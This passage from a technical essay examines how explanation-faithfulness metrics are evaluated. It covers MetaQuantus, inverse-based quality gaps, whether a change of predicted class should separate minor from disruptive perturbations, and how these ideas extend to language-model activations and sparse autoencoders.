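If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $m$ is 129, this is 0.011, but it would be about 2.8 if the same pictures were on a scale from 0 to 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do not say whether they divided by the image length. If they did, the tiny score reflects the pixel units and does not show that the metric fails to detect random explanations. Their decision tree's score of 0.000 would be equally uninformative, because the division would shrink almost any change in its explanations to nearly zero.

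Another problem with the Perfect Explanation Test is its assumption that a perfect explanation is perfectly stable. A tree's correct explanation can change abruptly when a feature crosses a threshold, as in the *ExSum* example of 2.99 and 3.01, and this tree had many thresholds because it had 64,337 nodes.

Testing metrics on cases with a known answer is still a useful complement to MetaQuantus. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that such tests can only rule metrics out, since a metric that passes in a simple, artificial case may still fail on a real network. MetaQuantus works with real networks but can fail to detect that a metric ignores the explanation. Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend scoring a random explanation alongside the real ones, on the model and data one intends to use. This simple check combines the advantages of both approaches.

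### Comparing an explanation with its reverse

*Evaluate with the Inverse* builds such a comparison into the metric. Its Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is the difference between an explanation's score and the score of a reversed version, in which the most important feature gets the smallest attribution, the second most important gets the second smallest, and so on. For example, the reverse of the attributions $(0.1,\,-0.1,\,9,\,4)$ is $(4,\,9,\,-0.1,\,0.1)$. A large gap suggests that the explanation is much better than a typical ordering of the features, while a gap near zero suggests that the order hardly matters.

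The usual alternative is to subtract the score of one random explanation. The researchers compared the two approaches with MetaQuantus, using three explanation methods. One metric in the comparison, Relevance Rank Accuracy, measures how many of the highest-ranked pixels fall inside the mask.

| Data set | Metric | MC with a random explanation | MC with the reversed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
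| Fashion-MNIST | Pixel-Flipping | 0.579 | 0.801 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Relevance Rank Accuracy | 0.599 | 0.598 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.585 | 0.587 |
| ImageNet | Pixel-Flipping | 0.634 | 0.849 |
| ImageNet | Relevance Rank Accuracy | 0.594 | 0.568 |
| ImageNet | Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.596 | 0.619 |

Pixel-Flipping improved greatly, reaching 0.849 on ImageNet, close to the practical ceiling of 0.875. Most of the gain came from disruptive inter-consistency, meaning that its scores got worse much more consistently after a disruptive perturbation. The differences for the localisation metrics were not statistically significant.

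Part of that gain may come from the model's output alone. In the earlier example with three features, removing them in the right order gives an area of 10.5 under the Pixel-Flipping curve, and removing them in reverse order gives 28.5, a gap of 18. If a perturbation halves the model's score and every feature's effect, the order is still right, but the gap shrinks to 9. The QGE score therefore gets worse even though only the strength of the model's response has changed, and MetaQuantus counts this as the correct reaction.

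Other experiments in the paper don't depend on MetaQuantus. On a small tabular dataset with ten features, the researchers scored all 3,628,800 possible orderings of the features, and QGE ranked 85% of pairs in the same order as the original metric. Matching that with random explanations took more than six per score, whereas QGE needs only one extra calculation.

Faithfulness Correlation again performed worst. Switching from a random explanation to the reversed one raised Kendall's rank correlation with the original ranking by 0.35 to 0.40 for two other faithfulness metrics, but by less than 0.01 for Faithfulness Correlation. The researchers think this is because the metric tends to give different scores for the same input each time it runs, which is consistent with its chance-level rankings in the 2023 benchmark.

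### Reliable metrics can still be wrong

Hedström and colleagues separate reliability from validity and also warn that the results apply only to the setting tested. All their experiments used image classifiers.

Some metrics in the benchmark are reliable but not necessarily valid. Complexity ranked the explanation methods perfectly consistently under weak noise, but it measures entropy, which does not depend on where the important pixels are. The Model Parameter Randomisation Test was practically level with Pixel-Flipping at the top of the ImageNet table, although Binder and colleagues had shown that this test can give explanations better scores for being noisy. A metric that does this consistently is still perfectly reliable, so MetaQuantus does not penalise it.

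Hedström and colleagues also used the four MetaQuantus scores to test whether metrics in the same category measure the same thing. Earlier studies had found little correlation between the scores that different faithfulness metrics give. Hedström and colleagues instead correlated the metrics' MetaQuantus scores and found more similarity within categories than between them, with a lot of variation.

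Similar MetaQuantus scores only show that two metrics have similar strengths and weaknesses. For the digits pasted onto photographs, Faithfulness Correlation scored 0.50, 0.94, 0.19 and 0.63, and Pixel-Flipping scored 0.53, 0.98, 0.29 and 0.61. Yet on the same kind of images, one of these metrics ranked the gradient method first and the other ranked it last, and MetaQuantus cannot show which was right. Dembinsky and colleagues reported in 2026 that the field still had no consensus on which metrics to use.

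An unreliable metric may still be useful for comparing explanation methods over many images. Inter-consistency checks the ranking of methods separately for each image, but researchers usually compare their average scores. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so a metric that ranks methods only slightly better than chance on each image, as Faithfulness Correlation did on MNIST, might still reveal a real difference over 1,024 images. The same metric would be little help to a doctor deciding which of two heatmaps to trust for one patient's scan.

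## Is a change of predicted class the right dividing line?

The predicted class is easy to check, but it captures little of what the model computed. The model's confidence can fall sharply without changing the class, and the class can change when the rest of the computation barely does. Models that predict a quantity have no classes, so this dividing line doesn't apply to them. Noise strong enough to change the class also often produces an input unlike anything in the training data. Some of these objections apply more to the definitions of Hedström and colleagues than to the tests they ran.

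### Large falls in confidence and small changes of class

Suppose a two-class classifier gives a photograph a 99% probability of showing a dog, and a perturbation lowers this to 51%. For another photograph, a perturbation lowers the probability from 51% to 49%. The first perturbation counts as minor and the second as disruptive, although the first lowers the probability 24 times as much.

The gap is even wider when measured in scores. With the usual conversion between scores and probabilities, the minor perturbation lowers the score by 4.56 and the disruptive one by 0.08. The score of the linear classifier with weights $(3,4)$ can fall by at most 5 per unit of perturbation length, so the minor perturbation must be at least 0.91 long, while the disruptive one can be as short as 0.016.

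With 1,000 classes, the top class's probability can fall from 99% to 1% without a change of predicted class, as long as the other classes share the rest about equally. The criterion also doesn't measure how different two classes are. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and under this criterion a switch from one terrier to another is as disruptive as a switch from a terrier to a fire engine.

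A fall to 51% matters for MetaQuantus because many metrics depend on the model's probabilities. If the probability of the original class halves, the area under the Pixel-Flipping curve may roughly halve too, and the metric would score worse on a test for noise resilience. But the noise in the minor tests is too weak for this to happen often. In the linear example, changing each feature by at most 0.001 changes the score by at most 0.007, which moves a probability of 99% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

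The objection is more serious for the disruptive tests. If the probability of an image's original class falls from 51% to 49% and the prediction changes, the image counts as fully disrupted, although there is almost no change for a metric to detect. The objection also applies to anyone who uses larger noise and keeps only the inputs whose predicted class stayed the same.

The best reply is that people act on the predicted class. If a bank grants a loan whenever the probability of repayment is above 50%, an applicant whose probability falls from 99% to 51% still gets the loan, but one whose probability falls from 51% to 49% does not. An explanation of the bank's decision must therefore account for the smaller drop. But the class is the wrong thing to check if the explanation is meant to cover the applicant's estimated risk, because it must then account for the larger drop, which leaves the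 class unchanged.

### Thresholds on probabilities and scores

The obvious alternative is a threshold on how far the output moves. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks measures of faithfulness down into the comparisons they make, how they assess each one, and how they combine the results. Choosing between a change of class and the size of a change is part of assessment, and existing measures differ on it. Infidelity, for example, uses the change in the class score, whether or not the predicted class changes.

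Another option is to compare all the class probabilities before and after the perturbation. *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.faithfulness*, from PyTorch Geometric, a software library for neural networks that process graphs, does this with the formula $1-e^{-\text{KL}}$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The result is 0 for identical outputs and approaches 1 as the divergence grows.

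The table applies these measures to four changes in a two-class problem.

| Probability of the original class | Class | Change in probability | Change in score | $1-e^{-\text{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.51 | Same | 0.48 | 4.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | Different | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | Same | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 to 0.9999 | Same | 0.01 | 4.62 | 0.04 |

Each of the three measures ranks the four changes differently. The rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 is the smallest change in probability but the largest change in score. Setting a threshold therefore requires choosing both a scale and a cut-off.

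A cut-off of 0.1 on the change in probability deals with the original complaint, since the fall to 0.51 becomes disruptive and the slip to 0.49 becomes minor. But the rise from 0.60 to 0.80 also becomes disruptive, even though the model predicts the same class with higher probability. The new cut-off also separates nearly identical cases, such as a fall of 0.099, which is minor, and a fall of 0.101, which is disruptive. Any threshold does this, but crossing the decision boundary at least changes the predicted class.

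Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, found that ignoring direction can also distort graded metrics. They studied Prediction Change, which, like Pixel-Flipping, replaces features in order of importance, in this case with baseline values. It ignores whether the replacement raises or lowers the feature's value. Take a linear classifier whose first feature has a weight of 3. Replacing a value of 2 with 0 lowers the score by 6, and replacing a value of $-2$ with 0 raises it by 6. The gradient predicts both changes exactly, but a metric that treats only drops as correct would count the rise as a mistake. On linear models, where the gradient is a correct explanation, it scored only marginally better than random attributions under Prediction Change.

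The replacement metric, Directed Prediction Change, takes the signs of the attribution and the perturbation into account. It also needs less computation than Infidelity, which relies on random sampling. On images of skin lesions, the new metric used 40 model evaluations and Infidelity used 640, and the median running time fell from 5,714 seconds to 577. Checking whether one perturbed input has kept its class takes a single evaluation.

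### A tolerance that allows both answers

The definitions have a gap that shows up only with continuous outputs. Hedström and colleagues call a perturbation minor if the predictions differ by at most some $\epsilon$ much smaller than 1, and disruptive if they differ by more than some such $\epsilon$, but the definitions don't require the two values of $\epsilon$ to be the same.

For numbered classes this is harmless, because two predictions are either identical or at least 1 apart. But suppose the output is a probability that falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The distance is 0.05, so the perturbation is minor with $\epsilon=0.1$ and disruptive with $\epsilon=0.01$. Every small nonzero change satisfies both definitions. Read literally, the definitions also allow a negative $\epsilon$, which would make every perturbation disruptive, including one that changes nothing.

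Choosing one positive $\epsilon$ before the test and using it in both definitions solves this problem, because every perturbation is then either minor or disruptive, but not both. The drawback is that $\epsilon$ is a new setting, which someone could choose to get the result they want. The University of Potsdam's *Explaining 4.0*, a report on a research project that produced several of these tools, describes how subtle changes to a metric's settings can make a chosen explanation method look better or worse. The project's countermeasure is the Mean Resilience Rank, a score that measures how stable the ranking of explanation methods is across settings. It makes sense to take the same precaution with $\epsilon$ by reporting results for several values and distrusting any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

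A designer could also use two cut-offs and drop the perturbations that fall between them. For example, a perturbation might count as minor if the class stays the same and its probability moves by less than 0.05, and as disruptive if the class changes and the original class's probability ends up below 0.3. This removes the awkward cases near the boundary, but it leaves fewer images and adds two adjustable numbers. The protocol for intrusion detection that requires similar confidence as well as the same class already uses a cut-off of the first kind.

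### Several labels, or none

If a classifier can give one input several labels, a perturbation that changes any of them counts as disruptive. Suppose a photograph has the labels "dog" and "car", and a perturbation blurs the car so that the "car" label disappears. If the model recognises dogs from the dog alone, the explanation of "dog" should stay about the same. But the perturbation is disruptive, so a metric that keeps its score for that explanation fails the test.

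The problem grows with the number of labels. If noise has an independent 1% chance of changing each of 80 labels, there is a 55% chance that it changes at least one. It would then usually count as disruptive, even though it rarely changes any given label. It seems better to check only the label being explained. Blurring the car would then be disruptive for "car" and minor for "dog", which matches what we expect of the two explanations.

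Regression is harder because it has no decision boundary. Hedström and colleagues leave the choice of $\epsilon$ open, and their condition that $\epsilon$ be much smaller than 1 has no fixed meaning when the output has units. A change in a model's estimate of a house price from 300,000 to 303,000 euros is 3,000 when measured in euros but 0.003 when measured in millions of euros.

One sensible way to set the scale is by the model's typical error. If its estimates are usually off by 20,000 euros, a shift of 3,000 makes little practical difference. Another is by how the estimate is used. If a bank lends only on houses worth more than 250,000 euros, that limit acts as a decision boundary, and the original criterion works again. Like the class criterion for classifiers, neither choice guarantees that the model's computation stayed the same.

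### When noise changes more than the class

Strong noise may move an input across the decision boundary, but it also makes the input unlike the training data (off-distribution). If a metric's scores then get worse, either effect could be the cause.

Hedström and colleagues limit the noise to the range of values in the test set to maintain the statistics of the data, but adding noise within that range still changes the statistics of the image. In the earlier example of an image that is 80% black and 20% white, noise between 0 and 1 triples the average brightness from 0.20 to 0.60, even with the results capped at 1, and turns the plain black background into grey speckles. Similarly, adding strong noise to the weights may result in a network unlike any that training would produce.

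They could reply that the cause of a metric's reaction doesn't matter. They expect a metric to respond to "information annihilation" in the explanation process, and heavy noise destroys information whether or not the class changes. That is a fair defence of the test as a way to detect metrics that never react. But in making it, they would give up the claim that crossing the boundary causes the reaction, and with it the reason for defining disruption by class.

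In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the same confusion in metrics that delete features. Many of these metrics paint the deleted pixels black, assuming this removes information. But if a classifier distinguishes black cats from white cats, black paint can add evidence for a black cat, and the model's confidence may rise when the pixels most important to its prediction are deleted. A photograph with half its area blacked out is also unlike anything in the training data, so when the prediction changes, a researcher can't tell whether the model lost the evidence for the class or behaved erratically on a strange picture. Zhu and colleagues found, using out-of-distribution detectors and measures of image quality, that the altered images lay outside the data distribution and looked highly unrealistic.

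### Filling the gaps with a diffusion model

Their method, FUD, rebuilds the missing parts of the picture so that it resembles ordinary data again. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps.

1. Keep the pixels that the attribution rates as important, and replace the rest with random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model gradually turn the noise into realistic content, while resetting the kept pixels to their original values.
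3. After about 5% of the steps, when the picture begins to resemble the training data, start pushing the new pixels away from the class under test.
4. Give the finished picture to the classifier. If the kept pixels really mattered, the evidence for the class should still be there.

In symbols, the direction of each step after the switch is

$$\nabla\log P(x_t)-\nabla\log P(y\mid x_t)+\nabla\log P(\tilde x\mid x_t,M),$$

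where $x_t$ is the current picture, $y$ is the class, $\tilde x$ contains the original pixels to preserve, and $M$ marks where they are. The first term makes the picture more realistic, and the diffusion model supplies it. The second makes the class less likely, and the third holds the kept pixels fixed.

The second term is meant to stop the image generator from filling in what the attribution left out. Given a dog's ears, a good generator could paint in the rest of the dog, and the classifier would then recognise the animal. The term is delayed because it comes from the classifier's own gradient, which means little while the picture is still mostly noise.

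Zhu and colleagues report that FUD's results differ significantly from those of earlier metrics, and they consider FUD more reliable. Its realistic test images are a good reason to expect an improvement. However, FUD steps against the classifier's gradient, as many adversarial attacks do, so some of the new pixels might lower the class score without removing visible evidence. The pull towards realistic images should limit this but can't rule it out. FUD also needs a diffusion model suited to the data, but it leaves the classifier unchanged. Retraining the classifier on damaged images would make them familiar, but the test would then apply to a different model.

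FUD grades explanation methods, and its masks don't fit the noise in MetaQuantus, which affects every pixel. But the same kind of reconstruction could produce perturbations that separate the two causes:

| | Picture resembles the training data | Picture is unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Class stays the same** | Replace part of the background with other realistic background | Heavy noise, keeping only images whose class survived |
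| **Class changes** | Replace the object with realistic background | Heavy noise, keeping only images whose class changed |

A metric that responds to the change of class should react in both cells of the bottom row. A metric that reacts only to the noisy pictures is responding to how unusual they are. For this comparison, noise that leaves the class unchanged is as informative as noise that changes it.

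Weak disruptive perturbations and strong minor ones are useful here because they separate a change of class from visible damage to the picture, though Hedström and colleagues saw no practical use in either. An adversarial image looks like the original but has a new predicted class, so a metric that reacts to it can't be reacting to obvious noise. The attack should go well past the decision boundary, because just beyond it the model's scores for the two classes are almost equal. This control is not perfect, since adversarial images may still be unusual in ways people can't see.

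A control that takes less computation is to test random explanations in the same way. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations of language models, compares each explanation with matched random ones under several ways of altering the text, so any general damage from unfamiliar text affects both. Even with this control, the results depended heavily on the alteration, with gaps of up to 44 percentage points between methods of altering the same kind of input.

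### Can we trust the probabilities after a perturbation?

A threshold on probabilities works only if the probabilities are reliable. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that models systematically give unreliable probabilities under the perturbations that explanation methods use, and proves that this lowers the quality of the explanations.

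Poor calibration can greatly change a feature's measured importance. Suppose a model is 97% confident that a photograph shows a dog, and 95% confident after we cover the dog's head. An explanation method that measures importance by the fall in probability gives the head an importance of 0.02. But if the model is right on only 60% of the covered photographs on which it is 95% confident, the calibrated probability is 60%, and the head's importance would be 0.37.

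With a cut-off of 0.1, the correction would also change covering the head from a minor perturbation to a disruptive one, even though the predicted class is "dog" both times. A common way to recalibrate a model is to divide all its class scores by the same positive number, which changes the probabilities but never the order of the classes. In this example, dividing the score by about 7.3 turns 95% into 60%.

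Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX, a method that recalibrates a model for the perturbations used in explanations while preserving its original predictions. Across several models and datasets, it reduced miscalibration under these perturbations more than the other approaches they tested. It also made the explanations more robust and better at identifying the features that matter across a whole dataset.

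Poor calibration is therefore an argument for using the class, because the class depends only on which score is highest. But the class can still be unreliable on strange inputs. If heavy noise makes the model classify every picture as a jellyfish, recalibration may lower its confidence, but the prediction will still be "jellyfish".

### Measuring how far things move

We can also drop the threshold and test whether larger changes in the model go with larger changes in the explanation, which a yes-or-no verdict can't show. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests whether features with larger attributions have a larger effect on the output, and reports both a strict binary score and a rank correlation. In the earlier example with true effects of 10, 2 and 1, attributions of 10, 1 and 2 swap the two small features, while attributions of 1, 2 and 10 would reverse the whole order.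 Both fail the strict test, but their rank correlations are 0.5 and $-1$.

*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) applies a graded approach to faithfulness as a whole. Five of its six authors also worked on MetaQuantus. Its criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), compares how far perturbations shift the model's outputs with how far they shift its explanations, and needs no threshold. PyTorch Geometric uses the same abbreviation for an unrelated measure.

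In a simplified version without GEF's geometry, we shrink both weights of the linear classifier by different amounts and record the resulting score and gradient for the input $(1,2)$, which initially scores 10.

| Weights multiplied by | New score | Class | Change in score | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.45 | Same | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 4.50 | Same | 5.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.05 | −0.45 | Different | 10.45 | 4.75 |

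Perturbations that change the score more also change the gradient more, so the rank correlation between the last two columns is 1. A random explanation would have a correlation of about zero on average over many perturbations. The correlation is undefined for an explanation that never changes, so such an explanation gets no credit. By contrast, sorting by predicted class groups the first two perturbations together, although the second changes the score ten times as much.

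Ordinary distances can be misleading because a network stretches some directions and compresses others, so steps of equal length can have very different effects. Differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, can address this by measuring a step by its local effect instead of its length. Hedström and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations overlooked this learned geometry, both in the model and in the explanations.

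Curvature also makes straight-line approximations inaccurate. At a probability of 0.99, the curve that converts scores into probabilities is almost flat. If the curve kept the slope it has there, lowering the score by 4.56 would lower the probability by only 0.045, to about 0.945, but the probability actually falls to 0.51. According to the University of Potsdam report, GEF is designed to correct for simplifying assumptions of this kind.

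Hedström and colleagues tested GEF on text, images and tabular data. They applied the same criterion to a range of methods, including simple local approximations of a model, explanations written by large language models, and descriptions of what parts of a network respond to. The last of these don't always explain a single prediction, so there may be no predicted class to check. Fast-GEF is a faster version for larger comparisons.

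A measure without a threshold still relies on the assumption that explanations and outputs should move together. When the bank raised its threshold for a loan, the decision changed but the gradient correctly stayed the same. Our simplified measure would give such an explanation no credit. Better distances would not obviously help, because the explanation doesn't move at all. The measure can also fail in the opposite case, where a correct gradient turns by 90 degrees far from the boundary while the output stays the same. A threshold-free measure also still has settings, because someone has to choose the perturbations.

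### When to use the class

A change of predicted class is the better criterion when the explanation is about a decision. A counterfactual explanation, for example, might describe what would have to change for a bank to approve a rejected loan application. Such a change crosses the decision boundary, so a test of the explanation should take the boundary into account. The class may also be the only criterion available, because some commercial systems return only a label.

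A change of predicted class is also useful for comparing models. Two networks can make the same decisions with very different levels of confidence, and a cut-off of 0.1 would treat them differently for that reason alone. With the class as the criterion, there is no cut-off that someone could tune to favour a particular explanation method.

A graded measure is better for regression, or for finding out whether a model's reasoning has shifted. Where probabilities are available, recording the change in probability next to the class takes almost no extra work, and it lets readers see how many of the "disruptive" perturbations changed the probability only slightly, for example from 51% to 49%.

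## Does the distinction carry over to language models and internal activations?

The distinction carries over easily to a language model's choice of the next word, but a whole answer has no obvious class. Hedström and colleagues perturbed inputs and weights but left internal activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) to later work. Other researchers have since perturbed the texts, weights and activations of language models, often without checking whether the prediction changed.

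### The next token as the class

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats each step as a classification with one class per token, so Qwen-3, an open model, has 151,936 classes. A perturbation is then minor if the most likely token stays the same and disruptive if it changes. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the most likely token as the class when it divides a model's hidden layers into regions.

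The token scores are a linear function of the final activation vector, so the formula for a multiclass linear classifier gives the exact distance from that vector to the nearest point where the highest-scoring token changes. The input text has no comparable distance, because the smallest edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token.

A change of class may mean very little, as with ImageNet's many dog breeds. If a language model assigns 12% probability to "quiet" and 11% to "silent" as the next word after "The house at the end of the street was very", a slight perturbation could swap their order with hardly any change in meaning.

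### Whole answers

Liang and colleagues also define a decision boundary for whole answers, as the set of prompts for which the two most likely answers are equally probable. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

The boundary for the whole answer can differ from the boundary for the next token. Suppose a model starts its answer with "It" 60% of the time and "That" 40% of the time, and the most likely continuation has a probability of 50% after "It" and 90% after "That". The most likely whole answer then starts with "That", because $0.4\times0.9=0.36$ is more than $0.6\times0.5=0.30$. If a perturbation changes only the first-token probabilities, to 75% for "It" and 25% for "That", the two answers have probabilities of 0.375 and 0.225, so the most likely answer now starts with "It". "It" is the most likely first token both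 before and after the perturbation, so the perturbation is minor for the next token but disruptive for the answer.

Liang and colleagues measure how close a prompt is to this boundary by squaring the difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely answers, which gives zero on the boundary. They can't compare every possible answer, because the number of possible answers for Qwen-3 at its maximum length has about 170,000 digits. Instead, they sample a limited number of answers, compare the two most likely ones in the sample, and prove limits on the error. But the sample can easily miss the most likely answer. If that answer has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 samples will miss it 99.9% of the time.

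Even the exact boundary would be too strict for testing explanations. As with a classifier that assigns many labels, a change to any one token counts as disruptive, even if it only adds a comma. A coarser class, such as whether the model refused a request, is closer to what people want explained, but it is harder to check than an image classifier's label because someone has to decide which answers count as refusals.

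### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Instead of attributing a prediction to input features, many researchers now explain a language model's activations, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_j$ are the directions, and most of the numbers $z_j$ are zero. Each direction is called a feature, and the hope is that each one stands for something people can understand, such as legal terminology. The explanation of an activation is the list of features that are active, meaning that their $z_j$ is above zero.

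Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the weight randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues to this tool. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained separate autoencoders on the activations of five networks:

- the ordinary trained model;
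- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) left in place;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word looked different each time.

They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. It then had to identify, from this description alone, whether the highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature.

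For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models.

A random network can produce readable features because its activations still record which tokens it received. Suppose the token vectors are sparse sums of some directions, $x=Dz$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has the same sparse $z$ but new directions. The description "active on the word *dog*" can therefore be correct for a feature in a random network. The features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks tend to respond to one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while in the trained model, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens.

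Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. In MetaQuantus's terms, the score lacks adversary reactivity, because it is hardly lower for a random network than for a trained one. But the score may still be correct, since descriptions of the random network's features can be accurate, even if trivial. A linear classifier with random weights raised the same problem for faithfulness metrics.

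### Random autoencoders on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one baseline, they fixed the directions $d_j$ at random values and trained the rest. In another, they instead fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In the third, they trained the directions but kept each one's cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

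| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is close to the test that replaces an explanation with a random one while keeping the input and weights fixed, and the usual metrics nearly fail it. However, the baselines are only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it, so training can still change the direction a lot.

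Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. This is stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, because here the true ones are known.

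### Stable regions and decision boundaries

Researchers can also change the activations partway through the calculation while keeping the text and weights fixed. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) multiplies a few activation vectors by suitable numbers to try to switch a model's prediction after "Rome is in" from "France" to "Italy". If the prediction switches, the scaling is a disruptive perturbation of the activations.

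Small changes to activations often have little effect. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes how the later layers can barely change for most of a gradual move from one text's activations to another's, and then change abruptly.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied this with pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt ended in "the street was very", which the model continued with "quiet", and the second ended in "the street was in", which it continued with "a". They took the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last token after the first layer, replaced $A$ with the mixture $A+\alpha(B-A)$, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step, they measured how far the last layer's activations had moved from the original ones.

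The distance stayed almost flat, jumped, and then flattened again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. In three pairs of dissimilar prompts, the difference in score between the two prompts' top tokens jumped similarly. Since "quiet" is ahead at one end and "a" at the other, the two must tie somewhere in between, most likely during the jump.

The edge of a stable region is where the output changes quickly, whereas a decision boundary is where the top token changes, whether quickly or slowly. Suppose the lead of "quiet" over "a" falls from 10 to $-10$ in two models, and both have a decision boundary halfway, where the two tokens tie. In the first model, the lead falls steadily as $10-20\alpha$. In the second, it follows $10\tanh(20(0.5-\alpha))$, which stays nearly flat, drops quickly around the tie, and then flattens again. At $\alpha=0.4$, the first model's lead is 2,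 which means a probability of 88% for "quiet" if these are the only two tokens. The second model's lead is 9.6, which means 99.99%. Only the second model has stable regions, one on each side of the boundary.

Stable regions would make the predicted class a better dividing line between minor and disruptive perturbations, because confidence would fall sharply only near a change of class. The distance rose almost steadily in randomly initialised models, whereas the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. Stable regions can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones in cases where the readability scores of Heap and colleagues could not. Janiak and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters in detail and saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma.

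### Do the edges match changes in the output?

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, directly compared the edges with the model's predictions. They rotated activations in a Llama model without changing their length and measured how quickly the activations a few layers later moved in response. They found areas of slow movement, which they call basins, separated by barriers of fast movement.

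Finlayson and colleagues then rotated activations from English text towards those typical of Chinese text and recorded the most likely next token at each point. In the examples they plotted, one basin produced English tokens and the other Chinese. The token could also change within a basin, so the barrier marked the change of language but not every change of token. They had removed the preceding text in these examples, which makes the predictions less like those in normal use.

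In a larger test, Finlayson and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 tokens of English web text, pushed each activation towards Chinese, and counted how often the next token was Chinese. The percentages in the table don't add up to 100 because some tokens, such as punctuation, don't belong to a particular language.

| How they chose the size of the push | Chinese token | Non-Chinese token |
|---|---|---|
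| Fixed, untuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on other text | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Far enough to reach the bottom of the next basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best size for each activation, found by trying them | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for the basin worked better than any fixed push size tested, so the basins help predict the output. But the gain over a tuned push was only about three percentage points, and some activations in the right basin still produced the wrong language.

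Basins may also be useful for whole answers. When Finlayson and colleagues moved a single activation at the start of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals, the model refused to answer. In this one example, perturbing a single activation changed the class of the whole answer.

As in input space, a perturbation's direction matters as well as its size. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), the researchers rotated activations in an early layer and measured the effect in the second-to-last layer. They report in a post on the same work that directions based on contrasts between texts had stronger effects than mixtures of such directions. This pattern was weaker for directions from sparse autoencoders and absent for random directions. Earlier, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024) found that moving towards another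 real activation affected the output more than moving in a random direction. The same researchers later wrote that the choice of random baseline might explain much of this difference.

The same caution applies to autoencoders, because replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction is a perturbation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites one study in which the replacement changed the next-token probabilities more than a random perturbation of the same length did, and a later study in which the effect was unremarkable compared with more realistic baselines.

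### Small changes to the text

Slightly rewording a text can also change which of an autoencoder's features are active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the single-token changes that would alter the active features most. These changes reduced the overlap between the features active before and after to roughly 20% to 30%.

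Replacing one token in a short sentence may change its meaning, so Li and colleagues also tried synonyms. These left an overlap of 66% to 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder. But no synonym switched on or off any of the individual features they had singled out, which were the most or least active. The instability therefore seems to affect mainly features between these extremes.

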